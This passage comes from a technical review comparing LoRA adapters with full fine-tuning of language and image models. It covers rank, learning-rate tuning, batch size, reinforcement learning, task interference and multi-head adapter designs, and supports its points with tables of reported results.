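At rank 896, the smaller penalty nearly doubled the effective rank and lowered every perplexity. The lower perplexity on held-out maths and translation data matters most here, because the adapters were trained on those tasks. Forgetting also fell, although the penalised adapters relied just as heavily on "intruder dimensions", directions with no close match in the pretrained matrix. The same penalty helped less at lower ranks. At rank 128, it lowered translation perplexity from 8.7 to 8.5 and left the training fit almost unchanged.

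These results count against the idea that a concentrated update is itself protective, but they do support limiting the rank. Between ranks 128 and 512, training perplexity fell while held-out perplexity rose for both maths and translation, which suggests overfitting. The unpenalised rank-128 adapter also did better on held-out text than any of the rank-896 adapters. Held-out perplexity rose more steeply for translation, which made up only 10 per cent of the mixture. This could mean that high ranks do more harm to the smaller parts of a mixture, though the experiment did not vary the proportions.

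The jump from rank 512 to 896 looks more like unstable training, because the fit to the training data worsened too. As in Arunan J's experiments, the default settings kept the multiplier α/r the same at every rank, which can make training unstable at high ranks. The penalty may have helped at rank 896 partly by stabilising training.

Updates spread evenly across their directions do not always prevent forgetting. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, had an effective rank of 816 on the same mixture, but its Wikipedia perplexity was 21.6, worse than ordinary LoRA's.

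Lion and colleagues also argue that concentration wastes capacity. Their method writes the update as two matrices with orthogonal columns and a small trainable matrix between them. On eight commonsense tests, with a separate Llama-2-7B adapter for each, it averaged 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than ordinary LoRA, depending on the rank. Most of the lead came from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where it scored 6 to 9 points higher. Without WinoGrande, the difference ranges from −0.2 to +0.6 points. Lion and colleagues also prove that their method converges faster on a simple matrix problem, so the gains may come from better optimisation.

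### Direct training of the same matrices

The rank limit no longer restricted Sawada and Goyal's adapters at rank 896, so comparing them with direct training should isolate the effect of writing the update as a product of two matrices. LoRA fitted the training mixture better than direct training did but caused more forgetting.

However, the two methods used different settings. Direct training used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 407 steps of eight sequences each, while LoRA used 10⁻⁴ for 1,557 steps of two sequences each. Sawada and Goyal did only one direct run and do not claim that its settings were the best available.

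Rounding may have held back direct training as well. The model's weights were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A change of 0.00003 to a weight of that size, roughly one AdamW step at that learning rate, would be rounded away. The entries of B start at zero, where bfloat16 values are much closer together, so they can register such small changes.

Sawada and Goyal also trained on each of the three tasks alone, this time with the same learning rate and batch size for both methods. The table again shows perplexity.

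| Training task | Direct, training | LoRA, training | Direct, Wikipedia | LoRA, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 1.77 | 1.83 | 18.7 | 18.8 |
| Hausa instructions | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Czech–English translation | 3.81 | 4.37 | 28.9 | 49.4 |

Direct training now fitted all three tasks better, though Sawada and Goyal had chosen its settings for the lowest training loss, which gave it some advantage on this measure. The better fit on the mixture therefore probably came from the settings, not the product form. LoRA forgot less than direct training after Hausa, about as much after maths and far more after translation.

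With a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, direct training and full-rank LoRA both reached a training perplexity of 3.98 on the mixture. LoRA had higher perplexity on held-out examples for both maths (2.11 against 1.89) and translation (7.1 against 4.1), so it overfitted more. Differences in settings could again be responsible, but there is no sign here that the product form regularises. This also makes it less likely that the product form explains the lead of rank 4096 on unseen tasks in Xin and colleagues' study. The frozen layers and the dropout are more likely explanations.

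### Evenness or size

The size of the update may matter more than how evenly it uses its directions. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) attributes the benefit of initialising from the pretrained matrix's singular values largely to larger weight updates, and obtains comparable benefits by setting the scale directly.

Sawada and Goyal also tested a version of LoRA that caps the largest singular value of each update without rewarding evenness. At rank 896, it reached a training perplexity of 4.40 and a Wikipedia perplexity of 15.7, close to the results with the smaller penalty. Its perplexity on held-out maths was slightly lower, at 1.81. But the cap also raised the effective rank, to 583, so its benefit could still come from evenness.

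They also varied when the penalty was applied. In a run of about 500 steps on Hausa, applying it from the start raised the effective rank from 341 to 838 and lowered Wikipedia perplexity from 21.8 to 18.9, but worsened the training fit. Starting it at step 400 raised the effective rank only to 430, yet lowered Wikipedia perplexity to 19.8 without hurting the fit. The late start thus achieved about 70 per cent of the reduction in forgetting with less than a fifth of the increase in effective rank, so something other than effective rank probably accounts for much of the benefit.

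To separate the two readings, researchers would need to vary the effective rank while holding training loss and update size equal, then measure held-out loss on the training mixture. They could vary the rank with Sawada and Goyal's penalty, since a positive weight spreads the update out and a negative weight would concentrate it. Rescaling the update after each step would keep its size fixed. Lower held-out loss for concentrated updates would support Awofeso and colleagues, and lower loss for evenly spread ones would support Sawada and Goyal. If the spread made no difference, update size or training stability would be the likelier cause. Training the same matrices directly, at the best learning rate for that method and with weights stored in 32 bits, would then show whether the product form has any effect of its own.

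## Comparisons with full fine-tuning when both are well tuned

Many of the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the experiments so far could come from the learning rate. LoRA usually works best at a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate puts at least one method at a disadvantage. When researchers tune the rate separately for each method, the two often perform about equally. But most of these comparisons use only one pass through the training data, which leaves little overfitting for LoRA to prevent.

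### How the learning rate can decide a comparison

With AdamW, each step changes each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate. Full fine-tuning applies this change directly to the model's weights, while LoRA multiplies a change to B by A before adding it to the weights. The entries of A start small (at most about 1/64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs under the usual settings), so the same learning rate changes the model less at first.

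The best learning rate for a task might be 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. If both methods use the lower rate, LoRA may learn too little, which can hide any advantage it has. If both use the higher rate, full fine-tuning may become unstable or overfit, which can make LoRA look better than it is. Too low a rate can also look like regularisation, because slow training limits memorisation just as early stopping does. Xin and colleagues' two rates differed by a factor of only 1.7, so at least one of their methods probably used a rate well away from its best.

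The tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning has been observed but not well explained. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a ratio of 9.8, regardless of the model's width. When they tried to derive the ratio, they got the width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. They suggest a ratio of around 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, because LoRA's steps are less effective early in training, when the matrix B is still close to zero.

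The best learning rate depends much less on rank when the update is divided by r and α stays fixed, because the division turns the sum of r terms in BA into an average. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that, with the division, the best rates at different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. Without it, the best rate halved each time the rank quadrupled. Arunan J and Sawada and Goyal kept α/r constant, which in effect removed the division. This is consistent with the signs of instability at their highest ranks.

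Using one learning rate for every rank can produce a false relationship between rank and results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* repeated an experiment in which a model picks up a hidden preference for cats from another model's output. With one shared rate, middle ranks picked up the preference most strongly. When each rank had its own rate, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank rose. Performance that peaks at a middle rank is therefore weak evidence of a balance between underfitting and overfitting unless the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank.

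Such tuning is uncommon. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. It also compared ten methods after a wide hyperparameter search, and their peak scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of each other. He and colleagues found that, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent on school maths, against 52.8 for ordinary LoRA, mainly because ordinary LoRA's first gradients were about a hundred times smaller. This advantage disappeared at higher learning rates.

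### Early claims of parity

Hu and colleagues reported that adapters on GPT-3's attention matrices matched or beat full fine-tuning, even at very low ranks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers revised this claim. In 2022, Chen and colleagues pointed out that earlier reports of parity for methods like LoRA had used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and compute the final score, and had rarely tested for significance. With separate validation data and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. A year later, Ding and colleagues found an average deficit of about 2 points over more than 100 tasks.

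Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found that part of LoRA's deficit relative to full fine-tuning came from which layers had adapters. On LLaMA-7B, adapters on two attention matrices per layer performed worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied programming and mathematics, where the gap can be larger.

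### A learning-rate search for every rank

Schulman and colleagues investigated when LoRA learns as efficiently as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The datasets were Tulu 3, a mixture of instruction data from many sources, and part of OpenThoughts3, which consists of reasoning examples. Each model saw each example once. The team measured log loss, the prediction error that training minimises, instead of benchmark scores. This avoids the problem in Xin and colleagues' study, where a score could rise because the model got the format right.

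High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank LoRA runs followed the same curve at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. In a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which Schulman and colleagues think may be random variation.

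They attribute the slowdown at low ranks to limited capacity. Earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on every layer has about 2.7 million trained parameters per unit of rank. At rank 16, it could therefore store about 87 million bits, enough to memorise about 87 million tokens. This estimate is rough, because a model can learn a task without memorising every token, and learning may become inefficient long before capacity runs out. Raising the rank in these experiments also increased the number of trained parameters, so the results do not show whether the rank limit or the number of parameters caused the slowdown.

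Performance also depended on where the adapters were placed. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices and a larger block, the MLP, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP alone, even with a similar number of trained values (rank 256 on attention, rank 128 on the MLP). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not help. The result held for Llama-3.1-8B and for a Qwen3 model that sends each token to only some of its MLP blocks. Schulman and colleagues suggest that the layers with the most parameters influence early learning most, so an adapter that omits them cannot imitate full fine-tuning.

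This may partly explain why LoRA did worse on seen tasks in the many-task studies by Xin and colleagues and by He, which adapted only attention matrices.

### Batch size

The comparison can also depend on batch size, the number of examples in each training step. On 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA's loss rose more than that of full fine-tuning as batches grew. The difference did not depend on rank, so they attribute it to training a product of two matrices. With batches of 32, the gap was small and shrank over time. The product form slowed learning here, with no sign of a compensating benefit. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap at larger batch sizes may matter little in practice.

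Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, found that the smallest batch is not always best. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples and searched for a learning rate at every batch size. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 points. It also explained a contradiction between PiSSA, which starts from the pretrained matrix's strongest directions, and MiLoRA, which starts from its weakest. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and the paper introducing each method had used a batch size that suited it. Ordinary LoRA beat both when trained at its best batch size.

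Lee and Lee found that the best batch size depended on the amount of data but hardly on the rank or model size. They did not test full fine-tuning, but their results imply that a fair comparison should tune the batch size whenever the amount of training data changes, including when researchers add tasks to a mixture.

### What a single pass can show

When training makes a single pass over the data, the model predicts each example before it has trained on it. The training loss is therefore close to a held-out loss on the same mixture, and there is almost no generalisation gap for LoRA to reduce. For this reason, the equal losses in Schulman and colleagues' experiments are not evidence for or against LoRA acting as a regulariser when training repeats data.

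These results count against the broader claim that limiting rank helps a model learn from any varied mixture. Tulu 3 is a varied mixture, and apart from mixed results for the 1B model, LoRA at best matched full fine-tuning on it. The lowest ranks did worse.

A test of regularisation would run the same search over several passes through the training data, with a separate held-out set. Yueran Ma's tuned image experiments come closer to this, and in them rank 1 kept a small advantage.

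### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Schulman and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, again searching over learning rates. Even rank-1 LoRA matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning, as far as they could tell given the noise in the results. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

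They had expected this because a reward carries little information. Their method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, and the resulting number is the only information training uses about whether the answer was good. If it carries about 1 bit, then 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trained values, almost ten times as many. In supervised training, by contrast, every token of a correct answer carries information.

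The argument sets an upper limit on how much the model can learn from the rewards. Only the experiments show that a rank-1 update can express the necessary change. The argument applies only to methods that learn from a single reward per answer, and a method that trained the model to predict its surroundings could learn much more.

The team also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger set of generally harder problems. LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically at their best learning rates, and their results were similar on competition problems outside the training data. If full fine-tuning had overfitted the training problems, LoRA should have done better on the new ones. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B was trained on human preferences.

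Others have reproduced parts of these findings. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 on maths problems for 500 steps in a guide also called *LoRA Without Regret*. Rank-1 LoRA, with a learning rate ten times higher, had the same average training reward as full fine-tuning. The comparison did not cover performance on new problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B when data were limited, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times higher.

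Schulman and colleagues' tuned runs on DeepMath also make it more likely that unstable training, rather than overfitting, caused the drop in accuracy that Kazakov and Javat saw at high ranks. Kazakov and Javat used a single training recipe, and accuracy fell from 79.3 per cent at rank 1 to 4.7 per cent at rank 128.

### Controlled comparisons on classification

Alderete and colleagues designed an experiment to remove these confounds. They trained two models to classify chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, each in one pass over 29,095 examples. One was an encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which processes it from left to right. Both had about 400 million weights and were pretrained on the same data. LoRA had rank 16 and adapted every linear layer. The default learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

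The table shows accuracy on new prompts from the same source, averaged over the two classes. Brackets give the standard deviation across random seeds. Each row has 15 seeds per method, except the row with a reason, which has nine.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification layer | Default | 82.6 (2.0) | 84.6 (0.4) | −2.06 |
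| Decoder, classification layer | Default | 78.0 (1.8) | 80.8 (0.9) | −2.75 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Default | 78.7 (2.0) | 81.3 (1.3) | −2.65 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Default | 82.7 (1.3) | 82.6 (1.5) | +0.08 |
| Encoder, classification layer | Tuned | 84.4 (0.7) | 84.1 (0.6) | +0.37 |

For the last row, the team tried six learning rates per method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their default rate, so the tenfold ratio between the default rates was right, but both rates were too high. On the validation data, the default rates made LoRA 3.4 points worse and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points worse. After tuning, the two methods were equivalent within the 2-point margin the team had set beforehand.

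The scale of the update may explain why the default learning rate worked so badly for LoRA. Alderete and colleagues multiplied BA by 16, while Schulman and colleagues' settings give a factor of 2 at the same rank. A larger multiplier has much the same effect on early training as a higher learning rate.

The fourth row shows that the training target matters too. When the decoder also had to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning 1.3. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of similar length did not help, so longer answers alone cannot explain LoRA's gain. Poor tuning may still account for part of the gain, because halving the learning rate raised LoRA's score by 1.7 points when the decoder wrote only a verdict.

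LoRA also showed no advantage on prompts from other sources. At the default rates, the LoRA encoder scored 63.8 per cent on a set of adversarial prompts, against 69.6 for full fine-tuning. On another test, it wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of harmless prompts, against 27.1 for full fine-tuning. Tuning might narrow these gaps too.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also perform about equally in image models. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, trained models to find man-made objects in underwater sonar images. They stopped training when validation scores stopped improving, which limits overfitting in both methods. On a 0-to-1 measure of finding targets with few false alarms, full fine-tuning of the larger model scored 0.698 and rank-64 LoRA scored 0.679. With three seeds per method, this difference is well within the margin of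 error, and the two methods also scored nearly the same on a smaller model. LoRA did as well at rank 4 as at rank 64.

LoRA's scores varied less between seeds than full fine-tuning's, with standard deviations of 0.011 against 0.019 in the larger model and 0.020 against 0.042 in the smaller. Lower variation would fit the idea that LoRA is less sensitive to chance features of training, but three seeds are too few to establish that its scores vary less. If both methods' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, the ratio of full fine-tuning's standard deviation to LoRA's would be at least this large about 25 per cent of the time in the larger model and 18 per cent in the smaller.

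The choice of rank can also reverse a result. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA on two of three sets of skin images. At rank 32, LoRA was slightly ahead on one of those two and level on the other. *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026), a study of models for radiotherapy, found that the two methods performed similarly on many tasks. It suggests that LoRA lowers the risk of overfitting by training fewer parameters, but similar scores are not evidence of this.

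### Tasks on which the two methods differ

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, trained three small language models on three tasks and found that whether LoRA or full fine-tuning did better depended on the task. The tasks were learning false facts (CounterFact), answering multiple-choice medical questions (MedMCQA) and turning questions into SQL database queries. The researchers tried two learning rates for LoRA and three for full fine-tuning, with two schedules for each. The scores are percentages from one run per setting.

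| Task | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Gemma-3-1B | 65.5 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.5 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Medical questions | Gemma-3-1B | 42.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
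| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| SQL | Gemma-3-1B | 72.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.3 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.8 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 74.4 |

Full fine-tuning's lead on false facts did not clearly hold up when the team repeated the task on Qwen2.5-1.5B with five seeds. Full fine-tuning averaged 71.0 and rank-128 LoRA 70.3, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. In this repeat, the team trained the model on all 21,919 facts and scored how often it preferred the new answers to those same facts, so the score measures how much the model absorbed rather than how well it generalises.

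LoRA again varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against 2.6, but it used half the learning rate of full fine-tuning. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, LoRA varied much more than full fine-tuning at the default rates and about as much after tuning, so how much either method varies seems to depend heavily on the learning rate.

The medical questions are a better place to look for regularisation, because the test questions were new and LoRA led on all three models. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that LoRA may filter out noise in the gradients. The scores give little support to the idea that the rank limit caused LoRA's lead, since rank 8 trailed full fine-tuning on every model and rank 128, the loosest limit tested, did best.

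Another experiment counts against the explanation from regression theory that discarding the full update's weaker directions removes mostly noise. Tang and colleagues took the updates from full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept only the strongest directions in each matrix, and tested the model again.

| Task | Rank | Truncated full update | Trained LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
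| Medical questions | 32 | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| Medical questions | 128 | 54.0 | 57.7 |
| SQL | 8 | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| SQL | 32 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| SQL | 128 | 73.1 | 74.0 |

On medical questions, the full update scored 55.4, and removing its weaker directions lowered accuracy at every rank, so those directions must have contained something useful. Trained LoRA still scored higher than the full update at rank 128. It must have reached a different solution rather than a cleaner version of the same one, perhaps because of its learning rate or training path. On SQL, truncating the full update to rank 8 brought the score below the pretrained model's 63.2, while a trained rank-8 adapter nearly matched full fine-tuning. A full update can therefore depend on its weak directions even when an adapter trained without them does not need them.

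Tang and colleagues' own method, MoLF, switches between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation during training. Each weight matrix is trainable and also has a rank-128 adapter. At every step, MoLF estimates how much updating the matrix or its adapter would lower the loss per trained value, then updates only the one with the larger estimated reduction. In all nine settings, MoLF scored higher than the better of the two methods or within 1.5 points of it.

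The benefit of choosing the right part to update is harder to establish. When MoLF updated both parts at every step, accuracy on medical questions with Qwen2.5-3B fell from 60.6 to 31.1 per cent in a single run. Choosing by coin flip worked almost as well as choosing by the estimate in four of five runs, but in the fifth, accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent. Unstable training may therefore explain the low score from updating both parts.

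Tang and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3-8B with maths data, this time at one learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Full fine-tuning solved 32.9 per cent of the test problems, MoLF 31.5 and LoRA 20.6. LoRA's answers hit the length limit in 70 per cent of cases, against 59 for full fine-tuning. Doubling the learning rate raised LoRA's score only to 21.9, but the team did not try the usual ten times the full fine-tuning rate, about 5 × 10⁻⁴, on this task.

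## When varied data need more rank than the adapter has

In the regression theory, a rank limit helps when the ideal update has low rank. Varied data can violate this condition, because an update that serves many kinds of task may need nearly as many directions as all their separate updates combined. A tight limit then removes useful changes along with the noise.

### How ranks add up

Suppose several groups of tasks each need a low-rank change to the same weight matrix, and one joint update adds all these changes together. The rank of the joint update is at most the sum of the ranks of the changes. It reaches this maximum if the groups' input directions are independent of one another and so are their output directions. If every group uses the same few input directions, or the same few output directions, the joint rank stays low however many groups there are.

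The same arithmetic applies to adapters trained separately and then merged. According to *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025), rank-r adapters for T tasks can together span up to T × r directions, if the matrix is large enough. *Compress then Merge* (2026) points out that a single rank-r adapter replacing them has to discard everything outside its own r directions.

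The earlier regression example, with 100 features, 50 outputs, 300 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, shows how much error this can add. Suppose the data now contain ten groups, each needing five directions. The strength of a direction is its singular value in the joint update, and dropping a direction adds the square of its strength to the error.

| Overlap between the groups | Joint rank | Estimation error at that rank | Cost of using rank 5, strength 1 | Cost of using rank 5, strength 0.2 |
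|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five directions shared | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three shared, two private | 23 | 2.4 | 18 | 0.7 |
| None shared | 50 | 4.2 | 45 | 1.8 |

A rank-5 adapter has about 3.6 less estimation error than full fine-tuning of the head. If the groups share all their directions, the adapter gets this reduction without adding any other error. If they share none, a rank-50 adapter has as many free parameters as the full head, so it doesn't reduce estimation error. A rank-5 adapter then drops 45 directions, which adds 45 to the error at strength 1, more than twelve times the reduction. At strength 0.2 it adds only 1.8, and the adapter appears to do better than full fine-tuning.

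That win is doubtful. The estimation error of 0.6 is valid only if the adapter can find real directions to keep, but directions of strength 0.2 are well below the noise level of about 0.5, so the adapter would mostly fit noise. A low rank beats full fine-tuning here mainly because it learns very little, and leaving the pretrained head unchanged would do better still, with an error of 50 × 0.2² = 2.0 compared with a predicted 2.4 for the adapter.

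In this example, the adapter's lead over full fine-tuning shrinks as the data become more varied. If a direction is useful to only one of G equal groups, its strength over the whole mixture is its strength within that group divided by √G. If each group has five such directions, each of strength s within the group, a rank-5 adapter loses 5s²(1 − 1/G), while its saving stays at 3.6. For s = 1, its lead is therefore about 3.6 with one group, 1.1 with two and −0.9 with ten. These figures are rough, but Xin and colleagues also found that the lead shrank when they spread a fixed number of examples over more tasks.

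### How much tasks share

Real tasks seem to fall between the extremes. *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (2026) compared adapters for different tasks and found that the strongest fifth of their directions, which made up 54 per cent of the sum of the singular values, were 89 per cent aligned. The weaker half, which made up 22 per cent, were only 3 per cent aligned. This suggests that an adapter with too low a rank for a mixture of tasks would keep what the tasks have in common and lose what is specific to each.

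Low alignment does not prove that tasks need their weaker directions, though. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two adapters for the same task and suspected it came from noise.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) derives a bound under which the rank must grow roughly in line with the number of distinct task directions or clusters of related tasks. Adding tasks without raising the rank then makes the tasks interfere with one another. Xin and colleagues' study fits the direction of this prediction, because the smallest rank that beat full fine-tuning on unseen tasks rose with the number of tasks.

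A model may need a high rank even when its training data are not mixed. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) trained a robot-control model on four manipulation tasks, both separately and together. Even the single-task adapters needed high ranks to reach full performance. Joint training made the results vary more between tasks, so no single rank worked well for all four.

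### Interference between tasks

An adapter compresses each input x into the r numbers Ax, and B builds the change in the output from those numbers alone. All tasks in the mixture share them. When r is too small, each task's gradient changes the same directions to reduce that task's own loss.

For example, a rank-1 adapter cannot fully fit two tasks if the first needs input 1 to raise only output 1 by one unit, and the second needs input 2 to raise only output 2 by one unit. It can fit one task perfectly and the other not at all, or it can partly fit both, with either input raising both outputs by half a unit. Each task then gets half of the change it needs, plus an unwanted change in the other task's output. The total squared error is the same in both cases, and a rank-2 adapter would remove it.

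If the first task supplies 80 per cent of the examples, the rank-1 update with the lowest average loss fits that task completely and does nothing for the second. A tight rank limit can therefore leave a small group poorly fitted while the average score still looks good.

More rank cannot resolve every conflict. When unidentified users want opposite answers to the same question, full fine-tuning fails as well.

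*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* measured interference by training Llama-3-8B on ten language-understanding datasets, first one at a time and then in all 45 pairs. Training on a pair gave worse results than training on one dataset for 20 pairs with full fine-tuning, 27 with LoRA and 33 with QLoRA. This order is consistent with interference being worse for more restricted methods, but only the QLoRA count is clearly above the 22 or so pairs that would look worse by chance if pairing made no difference. QLoRA does not tighten the rank limit, so the rank limit does not explain the rise from 27 to 33.

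### Adapters with several experts

Many researchers respond to interference by dividing the adapter into several parts, called experts or heads, and adding a router, a small trained layer that weights the parts differently for each input. Kohli, Feng and colleagues report in *EWoRA* that a single LoRA adapter struggles to capture the range of skills in a heterogeneous training set. They split a rank-r adapter into n adapters of rank r/n and add a routing matrix. With the same low-rank parameter budget, their method outperformed LoRA on heterogeneous data and generally matched or exceeded it on individual tasks.

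Splitting the adapter into n adapters of rank r/n still limits the update for any one input to rank r, but the router lets the update differ between inputs. Its success suggests that tasks benefit from separate treatment, but does not show that the original adapter had too little rank. One drawback is that an update that depends on the input cannot be folded into the pretrained weights after training.

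HydraLoRA, a widely used design of this kind, has one matrix A for all data and several B matrices, which a router combines. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024) motivate it by observing that the gap between parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning widens as the training data become more heterogeneous. They also found that adapters trained on different tasks had similar A matrices and distinct B matrices, and inferred that A captures what the tasks share. They attribute part of the similarity to initialisation. If the adapters all start from the same random A and training hardly changes it, their A matrices will still look alike.

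Their own experiments suggest that splitting an adapter matters much less than enlarging it. They trained LLaMA2-7B on Dolly-15K, a set of varied instructions, and tested it on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge.

| Method | Weights trained (%) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.062 | 43.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.124 | 45.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.248 | 46.6 |
| Four LoRA adapters of rank 8 | 0.248 | 46.9 |
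| HydraLoRA, rank 8, three B matrices | 0.124 | 47.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 49.9 |

Raising the rank from 8 to 32 added 3.4 points, and splitting the rank-32 adapter into four parts added another 0.35. HydraLoRA did slightly better with half as many trained parameters, but remained 2.7 points behind full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also outperformed every LoRA method in the tests of medicine, law, maths and programming.

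Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found similar results when they trained the image-and-language model LLaVA-v1.5-7B on a mixture of questions about pictures and open-ended writing. On VizWiz, a test of questions about photographs, one LoRA adapter scored 36.0, a routed set of adapters 37.4 and HydraLoRA 38.1. The routed set did better than single-domain training on some kinds of question but worse at recognising unanswerable questions, perhaps because strict separation prevented learning from transferring between domains. HydraLoRA's extra B matrices also gave it more trained values than the single adapter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the domains.

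### Equal parameters and tuned learning rates

HydraLoRA is known partly for scoring over 4 points higher than rank-8 LoRA on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks absent from the training data, after training on ten varied groups of tasks. But it had more than five times as many trained parameters. Liu, Chang and Wu (2025) repeated the test with a rank-30 adapter in *From Isolation to Alignment*. The table below includes R-LoRA, which gives each head its own random starting values and dropout, and M-LoRA, which is R-LoRA without the router.

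| Method | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 37.1 | 40.7 |
| HydraLoRA | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| R-LoRA | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| LoRA, rank 30 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| M-LoRA | 42.8 | 46.2 |

The larger single adapter beat HydraLoRA and tied with R-LoRA. Liu and colleagues chose rank 30 to match the parameter count of the multi-head methods, at 0.34 per cent of the model's weights. By the usual count, rank 30 on the two matrices they adapted comes to about 0.23 per cent, so the single adapter may have had fewer parameters than the multi-head methods.

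Some multi-head adapters still outperformed LoRA on new examples of tasks they had been trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on eight reasoning tasks with similar parameter budgets and three random seeds. LoRA averaged 76.4, R-LoRA 79.0 and M-LoRA 79.5. In a separate single run, HydraLoRA led LoRA by only 0.3 points. The size of the gains is uncertain because R-LoRA scored 78.0 in that run, one point below its three-seed average, and this gap is about four times the reported standard deviation.

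The advantage of several heads may have little to do with separating tasks. The heads in M-LoRA were very similar, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.85, but M-LoRA still outperformed the designs with more distinct heads. In a five-task experiment, removing dropout from M-LoRA lowered its score by 1.6 points, while removing the router from R-LoRA raised its score by 0.8. These gains are therefore better evidence that regularisation helps on mixed data than that tasks need their own directions, but the regularisation comes from dropout, not from low rank.

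Liu and colleagues also improved a single adapter by adding a loss term that pulls the tasks' values of Ax closer together. On the eight reasoning tasks, this raised the 3B model's score from 76.5 to 80.1. On the ten more varied groups, their method scored 50.1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 54.5 with the 14B model, compared with 49.5 and 54.2 for ordinary rank-10 LoRA. The gain may be smaller there because those groups have less in common to align.

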